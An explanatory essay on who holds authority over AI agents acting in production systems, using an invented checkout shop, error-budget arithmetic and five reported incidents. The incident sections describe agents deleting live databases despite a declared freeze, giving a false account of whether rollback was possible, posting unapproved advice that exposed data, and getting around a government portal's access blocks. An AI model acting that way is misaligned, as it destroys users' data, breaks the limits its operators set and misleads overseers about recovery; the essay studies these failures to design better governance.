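# Who decides what an AI agent may do in production: tolerable disruption, access, recovery evidence and suspension

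## What are decision rights, and why does an AI agent unsettle them?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal and carries them out using connected tools. Some companies now use agents to restart servers, shift traffic and roll back software releases in production, meaning the live systems that users and customers depend on. Someone has to decide what an agent may do there. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision and have it take effect, and people in at least five roles can plausibly claim one over the same agent.

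Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service at 2:20 a.m., and by 3 a.m. payments are failing. A remediation agent, which the shop uses to repair faults, reads the logs, traces the failures to the new version and prepares to roll back to the previous version. The service owner, who answers for what checkout does for its users, would approve the rollback because every failed payment is a lost sale. The site reliability engineer (SRE) on call, whose job is to keep services running, doubts that the old version can read the records the new one has been writing for forty minutes. The security team knows that the new version also closed a hole that attackers were using. The agent owner, who answers for the agent's purpose, configuration and behaviour, has seen the agent misread this kind of log before. An incident commander, who is directing the response to a wider network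 fault, has told everyone to leave checkout alone for now.

Each of them knows something the others don't, and the agent needs only a few seconds to act. The detail about the security fix is realistic. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's practice, warns that when releases follow each other quickly, a rollback can remove security patches that arrived in between.

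### Rights, permission, autonomy and accountability

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, defined a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it. Whoever holds one has power in the sense that their decision "will be operative". The word "right" has no moral content here. Decision rights are also limited. In the paper's example, a machine operator may run and maintain a machine but may not sell it and keep the proceeds. Similarly, an SRE may have the right to roll back a checkout release but not to shut down the checkout permanently.

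Technical permission is what the software allows someone to do, and it can differ from their decision rights. An engineer who changed teams a year ago may still have a working password for the checkout database, and so be able to delete the data without ever having been given the authority to do it. A service owner may have the right to stop an agent but no technical means of doing so.

Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent, a product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, also distinguishes permission from the need for approval. Permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource, and "run modes" determine whether it waits for approval before it acts. The agent needs both the permission and any required approval. Neither setting shows who in the company had the authority to choose it, and a company can give someone that authority by accident when it configures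 the product. Microsoft says that only people with an administrator role can authorise an "on-behalf-of" request, in which the agent borrows a person's own access for an action. If whoever installed the agent was given that role, they can let it act on checkout, whether or not the service owner knows.

Autonomy is how independently an agent acts within what it is allowed to do. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, cautions against equating it with delegated authority. An agent that may only restart one server, but does so without asking anyone, has little authority and a lot of autonomy. An agent with authority over every system in the company has little autonomy if it must wait for a person's approval each time. Asking how autonomous an agent is would therefore be a poor substitute for asking what it has been authorised to do and by whom.

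Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome afterwards, with or without the authority to change it. Accountability and authority were already mismatched in corporate computing well before AI agents. *Fix IT-Business Relationships Through Better Decision Rights* reports a survey of 89 senior IT executives, covering six kinds of decision from strategy to outsourcing. For each kind, the executives divided 100% of the "say so" among five groups (their own management team, top management, business units, IT units and vendors), then divided accountability for the outcome in the same way. On average, they gave their own team more accountability than authority for all six. The article concedes that these are the perceptions of one side. People are also more likely to complain of having too little authority than too much. But for strategy, investment, infrastructure and outsourcing decisions,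 a wider gap between accountability and authority was associated with a worse relationship between IT and top management.

An agent makes that gap easy to reproduce. The SRE who writes the morning report on a failed rollback may have had no way to prevent it. The agent can't take the blame instead, because agents do not face penalties or respond to career incentives as human decision makers do, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out. A person will have to answer for the rollback, and how the company has divided the rights determines whether that person could have stopped it.

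### What each of the five parties knows

The service owner is the person who can judge how much harm a failed payment does. That judgement informs the service level objective (SLO), a numerical reliability target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows in that period, here 0.1% of requests. A team can use it for anything that carries risk, especially new features.

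The target is deliberately below 100%. Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives change as the number one source of outages, so nobody could ever update a service that must never fail. In *Tenets of SRE*, an account of how Google runs its systems, Treynor Sloss (2017) attributed roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system. He also argued that the right level of reliability is a product question, not a technical one, because it depends on what users will tolerate and what alternatives they have. Google therefore wants the SLO to belong to someone with the power to trade reliability against the pace of new features. In a small company that may be the chief technology officer, and in a larger one it is normally the product owner. Either would count as the service owner in the checkout case.

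SREs look after the underlying systems. Treynor Sloss lists availability, speed, change management, monitoring, emergency response and capacity planning among their duties. They also want new features to ship, but Google's *SRE Engagement Model* says they work under different incentives from developers and mainly favour the long-term viability of a service over the next launch. Google generally keeps the ratio of SREs to developers below 10%, so one SRE team commonly works with several developer teams. Because of this breadth, the SRE on call at 3 a.m. may know that checkout and the stock system share a database that handles sudden restarts badly, but not that a sale starts at six.

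A security team has to consider people who want the agent to misbehave. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list prompt injection among the security risks of AI in production. In this attack, text that the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions, so a line planted in a log file could in principle steer the agent that reads it. Security engineers are also likely to rank harms differently from the service owner. An hour without checkout hurts the shop, but a rollback can't undo a leak of card numbers during that hour.

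The agent owner knows the agent itself, which is less stable than it looks from outside. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* lists what can change in an agent: the model, prompt, tools, configuration, persistent memory, learned skills and the other agents it passes work to. If the model changed on Tuesday and checkout started behaving oddly on Wednesday, the agent owner is best placed to connect the two. Agent owners have less reason to know how much checkout earns. They also have their own stake, because an agent that waits all night for approval can look like a poor investment, and this may influence how much they think it should do alone.

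The incident commander holds an unusual authority that ends when the incident closes. Incident command is a way of running an emergency in which one person directs the whole response and assigns defined roles. Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, in *Incident Management Guide*, trace Google's version to the Incident Command System, a US standard for emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. Google's main roles are a commander who coordinates, a communications lead who keeps everyone informed and an operations lead who works on the fault. These roles don't follow the reporting chain. At PagerDuty, a company that sells software for alerting engineers, the commander's decisions are final. The commander outranks everyone on the call and may remove even the chief executive from it, according to PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*. Under the same guide, commanders touch nothing themselves, not even a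 graph, and don't need deep technical knowledge. They keep track of who is working on what, which repairs have already failed and what to try next.

Google's *Managing Incidents* adds the rule that only the operations team should modify the system during an incident, and illustrates it with a made-up outage. After a rollback doesn't help, Mary, the engineer on call, wakes the code's main developer, who calls a colleague named Malcolm. Malcolm is certain that one simple change will help the remaining servers, and he deploys it without telling Mary. The servers restart with the change and crash. Malcolm had technical permission, good intentions and a theory, but no decision right. A remediation agent would be in the same position if it rolled back checkout after the incident commander had told everyone else not to make changes.

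### What changes when the actor is an AI agent

Part of the problem with agents is older than agents, because companies were often already vague about these rights. *A Matrixed Approach to Designing IT Governance* reports that, in a study of almost 300 enterprises, on average only one in three senior managers knew how their company governed its IT. Companies could tolerate this vagueness for a long time, partly because their software did the same thing every time and their people usually checked with colleagues before doing something drastic.

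A conventional script for checkout might restart any instance (one running copy of the service) that uses more than 90% of its memory. Whoever reviews that script decides in advance what will happen whenever memory runs high, so no judgement is left to make when the script runs. The reviewer has the full text to read, and the service owner can object before the script is used.

An agent chooses its action at run time. Microsoft promotes this as an advantage over rigid scripts, since its agent may answer the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, depending on what it has found. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents for a similar reason. They say Google's systems have become too complex for traditional, deterministic automation to handle fully. This flexibility is probably useful, but it means that nobody can review the decision in advance, since it hasn't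 been made yet. A reviewer can examine the agent's instructions, its past behaviour and the limits placed on it, but none of these shows exactly what it will do to the service.

A second difficulty is that an agent with general tools can produce the same effect in several ways. Microsoft tells customers that its agent can execute any action available through the Azure command line. Suppose the shop forbids its agent to roll back checkout without approval. The agent might still send all the traffic to a region where the new version has not yet arrived, or deploy the old code under a new version number. Customers would see much the same result. A rule that covers only actions called "rolling back" misses these equivalents, and the agent could use one without trying to evade the rule. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) also notes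 that ordinary access checks assess one request at a time, while a series of individually permitted actions can add up to a change that no one authorised.

An agent's speed also unsettles decision rights. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises its DevOps Agent as an "autonomous on-call engineer" that begins investigating the moment an alert comes in. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect an agent's failures to spread further and much faster than a human operator's, though they give no figures. Fast automation predates AI agents. Treynor Sloss was already recommending automation that detects a bad release and rolls it back, because people get tired and inattentive and add delay. But unlike a script that somebody has reviewed, an agent may do something nobody has considered, and finish before any of the five parties has begun to respond.

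Agents also cross boundaries that people in the company usually observe. Microsoft says one Azure agent can connect to a customer's systems on AWS and Google Cloud, with identity, access and approval as separate controls. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS's agent gained the ability to investigate applications on Azure and on customers' own premises when it reached general availability. Investigating is harmless enough, but acting on one service can affect others. For example, shifting checkout traffic from one region to another moves load onto databases that belong to a different team, whose service owner may never have heard of the checkout agent. One agent can also produce instructions for another. AWS describes its agent producing a mitigation plan with directions that a second agent can implement. If the plan is wrong, it isn't obvious which agent's owner made the decision.

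Perhaps the deepest change concerns restraint. Companies have always given trusted engineers more permission than they were meant to use, and relied on them to hold back. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* argues that organisations can't assume an agent will recognise an exceptional situation and limit its own actions. People don't always hold back either, as Malcolm shows, so this is a difference of degree. It still matters a good deal, because companies relied on professional judgement to prevent actions that the software allowed but the company didn't intend, and mostly didn't write those limits down.

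The same paper adds that an agent's authority can become unsuitable even if the agent doesn't change. This can happen when a system it depends on degrades, a security control fails, or the people responsible become less willing to take risks. For example, a rollback that was safe in March may be dangerous in November because the underlying database has changed. Someone therefore needs the right to reconsider the agent's authority, as well as the right to set it initially.

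Companies report that they already use such agents in production. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe AI Operator, Google's agent for production alerts, as a first responder that has run in thousands of incidents. It needs a person's approval for critical operations and acts alone on minor ones.

### The checkout example

The invented shop serves as a running example. Its checkout service receives 10 million requests every 30 days and has an SLO of 99.9%, so up to 10,000 requests may fail in that time. Its remediation agent can restart instances, shift traffic between regions and roll back releases. Checkout relies on a payments service and a stock database that other teams own. The five parties are the same as in the 3 a.m. case, except that the shop has an incident commander only during an incident.

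The decisions to assign are these:

- Who decides how many failed checkouts the agent's own actions may cause before it must stop or ask?
- Who decides which systems, data and operations the agent can reach, and whether these include the payments service and the stock database?
- Whose approval does the 3 a.m. rollback need, and who may decide that the next one needs none?
- When the error rate falls after the rollback, who judges that checkout has recovered, and on what evidence?
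- If the rollback makes things worse, who may take away the agent's ability to act, and who may give it back?

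## What has gone wrong when nobody had settled who decides?

In five incidents between July 2025 and June 2026, agents caused harm that nobody with the authority to do so had agreed to accept. Three involved the deletion of live systems or data, one a leak inside Meta, and one a break-in at an Australian government website. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, unnamed employees and companies with a reputation to protect, so some details are still disputed.

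### Kiro and the AWS disruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make certain changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the set of computing resources that a service runs on, and a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system followed. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, published by The Decoder, attributes this account to a February 2026 Financial Times report citing four people familiar with the matter. Developers often rebuild test environments from scratch without harm because nobody depends on them, but when a live system is rebuilt, customers can't use it until the rebuild finishes.

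According to the same account, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools that engineer's permissions. A change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers could go ahead without it. The engineer running Kiro could have stopped the deletion, but nobody else had to see the plan first.

AWS apparently had a rule about who approves risky changes, but it did not cover an agent working with an engineer's permissions. If the shop's remediation agent used an SRE's access, the service owner could lose their say over checkout rollbacks in the same way.

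### "User error" or "AI error"?

Amazon rejected the Financial Times' account. In a public statement, it blamed the interruption on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not on AI. It said that only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, had gone down, and only in one of 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, according to Amazon, and no customer contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

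Much of this is compatible with the newspaper's version. An outage can last 13 hours and still be small if it affects only a cost-tracking tool in one region, and both accounts trace the damage to permissions. The two accounts conflict over a second outage, which the Financial Times linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

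The rest of the dispute is about what to call the cause. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same error, but points out that in this case an agent made it. Landymore, in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, thinks that blaming the employee when the AI goes wrong excuses the managers who pushed its use. Employees said that Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

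"User error" and "AI error" explain different parts of the event. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, and Amazon is right that an ordinary script with that role could have done the same. The role doesn't explain why Kiro chose deletion as the repair, when an experienced engineer with identical permissions would probably have hesitated. Neither label identifies who at AWS had authority to let Kiro work on that system with that role. Yet calling it "user error" holds an engineer accountable who may have had no say over how broad the role was. Outsiders can't check whether that happened because AWS never shared its internal report on the incident, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

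Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. Amazon presents this as routine learning from a minor event. But the change affects who must approve access, so AWS presumably saw a weakness there, however the cause is described. Last Week in AWS, an independent newsletter, objected that the reviews depend on the same people Amazon has been laying off by the thousands. That is a fair worry, since a reviewer with no time to read the plan adds little protection.

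Sign-off rules came up again in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site. One outage blocked checkout, account access and pricing for about six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Financial Times obtained an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for such changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Fortune (2026) adds that the newspaper had seen two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and that the later version omitted the reference to AI.

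Amazon disputes this reporting too. In its second statement, Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. It is therefore uncertain whether the senior sign-off rule ever took effect as reported.

NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages. Know Details*, relaying Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes a wider measure, under which engineers would need two reviewers for changes to about 335 critical retail systems for 90 days. It also reports that Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March, which the AI tool Q helped to trigger, and 6.3 million in another on 5 March, after someone deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval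 process. If those figures are right, Amazon lost far more orders that week from the bypassed approval than from the outage Q helped to trigger.

By November 2026, Amazon had also revised its role guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*. This may ease the pressure that Landymore criticised.

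### A freeze that Replit's agent could ignore

In the Replit case, it was always clear who had authority. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, tried out an AI agent in July 2025 from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Huang (2026) recounts in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the agent performed well enough for eight days and that Lemkin wrote his most important constraints in capital letters. He had also declared a freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent then deleted the live database, which, according to Fortune (2025), held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

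Lemkin relied on the agent that had caused the damage to tell him whether he could get the data back. It replied that Replit's rollback function wouldn't work in this situation. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, which could have given him reason to doubt the agent. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claims if he had known then what he had since learned.

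Nobody disputes that Lemkin had the right to order a freeze on his own project. But the right to decide includes having the decision take effect, and his freeze was only a text instruction to the agent, which kept its working access to the live database throughout. Lemkin had no equally effective way to stop it, because Replit decided how the platform separated development work from live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback systems and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan without touching live systems. Replit had therefore always had the right to set this access limit, and had used it, perhaps without much thought, when it let a development agent reach production data by default.

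The agent also generated an explanation in which it had panicked after getting empty results. This is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its mistakes even when the account is wrong about their cause. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's social media posts, though Masad's reply confirms that the agent deleted production data.

### PocketOS and the token nobody had checked

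Nine months later, a small company called PocketOS lost its production database in a similar way. Its software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. Some of these firms cannot operate without it, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the next day.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system. It used an API token, a kind of password for software, to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume contained the production database and its backups. The deletion disrupted PocketOS and its customers until Railway helped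 recover the data.

PocketOS hadn't realised how much access the token its agent found would allow. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and used the token to delete the volume, in an attempt to fix the problem. A commentary on bubbles.town adds that the token was created for adding and removing web domains, and that Railway required no confirmation before a deletion. The Verge urges caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own report. But the incident record also shows that the token allowed more than PocketOS expected, so that point is reasonably secure.

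Nobody at PocketOS had decided whether a coding agent could delete production data, because they didn't know that the token made it possible. Crane, the founder, could presumably have restricted or removed the token, but he had no reason to think he needed to. Railway knew what its tokens could do and could have required a confirmation or stored the backups elsewhere, but it had no obvious way of knowing that this customer had left a token where an agent would find it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed both the agent and Railway's infrastructure. If the deletion really took nine seconds, no person could have stepped in once it had started, so someone would have had to set the limit beforehand.

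### Harm through advice at Meta

An agent can do damage in production without having access to it. In a case reported in March 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. Sensitive company and user data became available to employees who weren't authorised to see it.

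AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* describes the advice as inaccurate. Somebody presumably followed it, since a forum post can't expose data by itself. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about two hours and that Meta classed it as "Sev 1", a label for serious incidents. That entry is a machine-written summary of press coverage, so its details may be unreliable. Meta confirmed the incident to The Information but said "no user data was mishandled".

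The agent used only a modest permission, to post text on a forum. The engineer could have stopped the post if the tool had waited for approval. Whoever followed the advice could have checked it first, though a reader of a work forum may well assume that the colleague behind a post has already checked it. The owner of the exposed data could also have intervened if the change needed their agreement.

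Amazon's incident with the outdated wiki, in the same month, was similar. An engineer acted on bad advice from an agent. Tighter limits on what agents can reach in production would have prevented neither incident, because a person made the change in both cases. The right to approve the change mattered more, and it shouldn't move to someone else or disappear just because an agent suggested the change.

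### The Medicare portal and the duty to tell

In the last case, the service owner worked for a different organisation and had never agreed to give the agent access to its systems. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent researched public spending on medicine. One of its sources was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the government agency Services Australia. When the portal blocked some of the agent's requests, the agent got around the restrictions and reached non-public files.

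The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI might have caught the agent if it had watched its test runs more closely. Services Australia might also have caught it, but its systems missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

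What happened afterwards bears more directly on decision rights. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and notified Services Australia, whose system its agent had entered, on 10 September. The company therefore took 54 days to discover the intrusion and another 30 to report it, and then only by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws.

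The Australian side evidently had no quick route for such a message either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next few days from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, but nobody at Services Australia noticed it until a daily mailbox check almost 36 hours later. A weekend went by before staff began testing whether the report was valid, and they confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

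OpenAI attributed its month of silence to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said this was not good enough, and added that the company had been trying to come up with a standard for its voluntary actions.

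This testimony fits a company where nobody was clearly responsible for telling an outside service owner, or had the authority to do so before all the facts were known. It would also fit a company that was in no hurry to publicise an embarrassing failure. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

The delay mattered even though the leak was minor. Until someone told it about the breach, Services Australia had no reason to look for the weakness, check for other damage or reconsider keeping an old portal running. Once the government knew, the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected platform, which she could have done in August.

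Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company now says it will notify affected parties immediately. It alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon credited this to new real-time monitoring, so the new notification policy may explain only part of the improvement.

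### Would clear decision rights have prevented these incidents?

Unclear authority is only one possible explanation. Another is that the agents had too much access, which is hard to deny for the three deletions. If their permissions had excluded deleting live resources, Kiro, Replit's agent and the agent at PocketOS could have done nothing worse than fail, however vague each company was about who decides. But somebody has to choose the permissions, and at AWS and Replit the excess access looks like the result of a decision that someone made badly or by default.

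Poor judgement by the model also played a part in all five cases. A more sensible agent wouldn't have deleted a database to get past a credentials problem, and would have taken the Medicare portal's refusals as final. Better models may well make such errors rarer, but good judgement doesn't give an agent the authority to decide. People with good judgement work under approval rules too, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which decision will be bad.

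Huang offers a different explanation, building on Tallam's point that individually permitted actions can add up to a change no one authorised. Huang argues that companies authorise agents at the wrong level. A user approves a task and the software checks single operations, but nobody is asked about the outcome. This describes the Kiro case quite well, since the engineers authorised help with some changes but nobody authorised the judgement that deletion was the right repair. It is less convincing for PocketOS, where a single deletion did the damage and a confirmation step could have prevented it. Huang's argument is probably stronger for long sequences of harmless-looking steps than for the cases that have made the news so far.

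Clear decision rights would probably have made the most difference at AWS. If the usual second approver had also had to approve changes made through Kiro, they would have seen the plan to delete a live environment and might well have refused. At Meta, a firm rule requiring the data's owner to approve changes to who could see it would probably have prevented the exposure. Requiring the engineer to approve the forum post would have been less reliable, because the engineer might have believed the answer too.

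They would have done little for Lemkin, who already had the authority and needed software to enforce it. Similarly, Crane at PocketOS could have written down exactly who decides what and still lost the database, unless the document also made someone responsible for finding out what each token could do. In the Medicare case, a clear duty to notify could have eliminated most of the 30 days between discovery and the email, though it wouldn't have kept the agent out of the portal.

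The five published incidents are also a selected sample. Lemkin and Crane chose to post about their losses, and employees talked to reporters about AWS. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because it rechecked billions of old test and training runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Companies have little reason to announce damage they repaired quietly, and an agent that stops when it should isn't news. These cases therefore can't show how often agents cause harm, or how much of that harm comes from unclear authority. They probably also over-represent sudden deletions. An agent that made checkout slightly less reliable every week could cost the shop more money than a single bad night, and reporters probably wouldn't hear of it.

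## Who decides how much disruption an agent may cause?

An agent that repairs live systems will sometimes make them worse, so a company that uses one in production accepts some harm. Tolerable disruption is the most harm the agent's actions may do to a service before the agent must stop or ask. The service owner has the best claim to set this limit, because they answer for outages and can estimate how many customers will buy elsewhere after a failed payment instead of retrying. An SRE can predict how many payments a traffic shift might break, but is less able to judge whether the shift is worth that many failed payments.

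Service owners aren't always the only people who answer for an outage. Google's *Product-Focused Reliability for SRE* describes a model in which SREs are accountable for the reliability of a product's critical functions. If the shop worked this way, the SREs would also answer for the agent's mistakes. That seems a good reason to let them refuse a disruption limit they can't defend, but not to let them decide alone how much disruption customers should put up with.

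### Turning the judgement into a budget

Google asks three groups to agree to an SLO. Product managers must agree that performance below it would be unacceptable to users. Developers must agree to reduce risk if the error budget runs out. The team that runs the live system must agree that it can meet the target without "Herculean effort" and burnout. The same groups then approve a written error budget policy, which sets out what will be done when the budget runs out and by whom. If they can't all agree to enforce the policy, Google tells them to revise the SLO or how they measure it.

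Under the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a team that exceeds its four-week error budget halts all changes except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must hold a postmortem, a review of what went wrong and what to fix. The chief technology officer resolves disagreements about the calculation or the response. The main benefit of such a policy is that people settle these questions before an outage, when they don't yet know whose release or agent will be at fault.

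This arrangement transfers to agents fairly easily. The agent's owner takes the developers' place and must accept restrictions once the agent has used up its allowance. This is an extension of Google's method that Google does not report using. Papapanagiotou and colleagues mention that Google considers the state of the error budget when it assesses an agent's proposed action, but they describe no separate allowance for the failures that agents cause.

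### What one bad traffic shift costs

The shop's SLO allows 10,000 of checkout's 10 million requests to fail every 30 days. If traffic were perfectly even, that would equal 43.2 minutes of full outage. If the service owner gives the remediation agent a tenth of this allowance, the agent may cause 1,000 failures, or about 4.3 minutes of full outage. The other 9,000 failures are left for new releases, broken hardware and human error.

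If the agent ends one full outage 20 minutes before a newly woken engineer could, it saves about 4,600 checkouts, more than its allowance lets it lose in four months. The service owner might reasonably accept an allowance of a tenth for that reason, even if it may sound generous for software meant to repair things. But they probably shouldn't increase the allowance as a reward for such rescues, because one rescue in March could then make a serious failure in April acceptable.

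If the agent sends half of all checkout traffic to a region that can't reach the payments service, about 116 checkouts fail every minute, and the agent uses up its allowance in under nine minutes. About 2,300 checkouts fail if an engineer takes 20 minutes to notice and reverse the shift. That is 23% of the whole service's budget, enough to require a postmortem under Thurgood's rule.

A burn-rate rule can react sooner. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines burn rate as how fast a service consumes its error budget, relative to the SLO. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. The bad shift makes half of all requests fail when the objective allows 0.1%, so the burn rate is 500 and the budget would last 86 minutes. As a starting point, Google suggests alerting an engineer when a service uses 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. For checkout, 2% of the budget is 200 failures, which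 the bad shift causes in under two minutes. The shop could use the same signal to halt the agent automatically.

Halting the agent doesn't move the traffic back, however. Checkouts would keep failing at the same rate until someone reversed the shift, so the shop should set up an automatic reversal before it lets the agent act.

| Response to the bad shift | Failed checkouts | Share of the agent's 1,000 | Share of the service's 10,000 |
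|---|---|---|---|
| A rule halts the agent at 200 failures, and automation reverses the shift two minutes later | about 430 | 43% | 4% |
| An engineer reverses the shift after 20 minutes | about 2,300 | 230% | 23% |
| Nobody reverses the shift for an hour | about 6,900 | 690% | 69% |

To limit slow damage, the shop also needs to keep a running total of the failures the agent causes and stop it at 1,000. Google suggests opening a ticket, a task for the next working day, when a service uses 10% of its budget in three days. For checkout, that is 1,000 failures, the agent's entire allowance. An agent that broke 330 checkouts a day would never trigger the faster alerts, and would have used almost all of its allowance by the time anyone opened a ticket.

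Real traffic is uneven too. At 3 a.m. the same shift might break only a few checkouts a minute and look harmless until the sale starts at six. Google recommends generating artificial requests when real ones are scarce, but warns that these can hide a fault that affects only real users. The agent can also make changes in small steps. If it moved 1% of the traffic first, about two checkouts would fail each minute and its allowance would last more than seven hours. But when checkouts in the original region are already failing, small steps leave customers there waiting longer for a fix.

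Someone must also decide which failures count against the agent. Checkout was already failing when the agent acted at 3 a.m., and the agent owner has a motive to blame the release. One workable convention is to count every failure above the level just before the agent's action, until someone reverses the action or checkout recovers. This will sometimes blame the agent for failures it didn't cause, but it avoids an argument during the incident, and the chief technology officer can hear appeals later.

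### Budgets for the agent's own performance

Some products offer an "error budget" for agents that measures the agent's own performance rather than its effect on the service. Microsoft's (2026) toolkit for governing agents includes SLOs, error budgets and circuit breakers, which cut off an agent after repeated failures. The indicators in its tutorial include task duration, task failure rate, cost per task and the success rate of tool calls. These are useful to an agent owner, but they would miss the bad traffic shift, in which the tool call succeeds and the agent finishes promptly while half the shop's payments fail. The service owner still needs a limit based on harm to the service.

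Claw Times, a website that cites a Microsoft post about the toolkit, reports that the software automatically restricts an agent when its safety indicator falls below 99%. If that indicator measures the share of actions that comply with the rules, an agent could break a rule once in a hundred actions without being restricted. That may be tolerable when the violation is a forbidden restart, but not when it is a deleted database.

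### Harms that no error budget captures

An error budget covers only what the company counts as a failure. In a worked example, Google counts responses with a server error code as failures and all other responses as successes. Under that definition, an agent could roll back checkout to an old version that misreads new records and charges customers twice, without using any of the budget, because each wrong charge would count as a successful request. A response that sends customer records to the wrong person would also count as a success.

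More indicators would help with some of this. Google suggests measuring correctness, the share of records that produce the right result, and durability, the share of stored records that users can still read. But a percentage is a poor way to limit lost data. If the shop had ten years of evenly spread orders and the agent destroyed today's, the shop would lose about 0.03% of its records. It would still meet a 99.9% durability target, but it wouldn't know what to send today's customers.

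Rare disasters are also hard to budget for. Suppose the agent takes 20 risky actions a month, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of taking checkout down for two hours. These actions would cause an average of about 560 failures a month, well within the agent's allowance. But in nearly every month the agent would cause no failures, and about once every four years it would cause 28,000, almost three times the whole service's monthly budget. More likely than not, it would cause no outages in its first two years, so the service owner could easily conclude that it was safe when it had only been lucky.

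*AI Agent Reliability Engineering in 2026*, a practitioner's article, argues that agent failures are correlated, because a change to the model or its instructions affects every later request of the same kind. It therefore recommends watching the burn rate. That advice is sound for failures that build up over minutes, but no burn-rate rule would have saved PocketOS's database if the agent really deleted it in nine seconds. Google acknowledges a similar limit for very reliable services. With a 99.999% objective, a full outage uses up the monthly error budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have collected the data.

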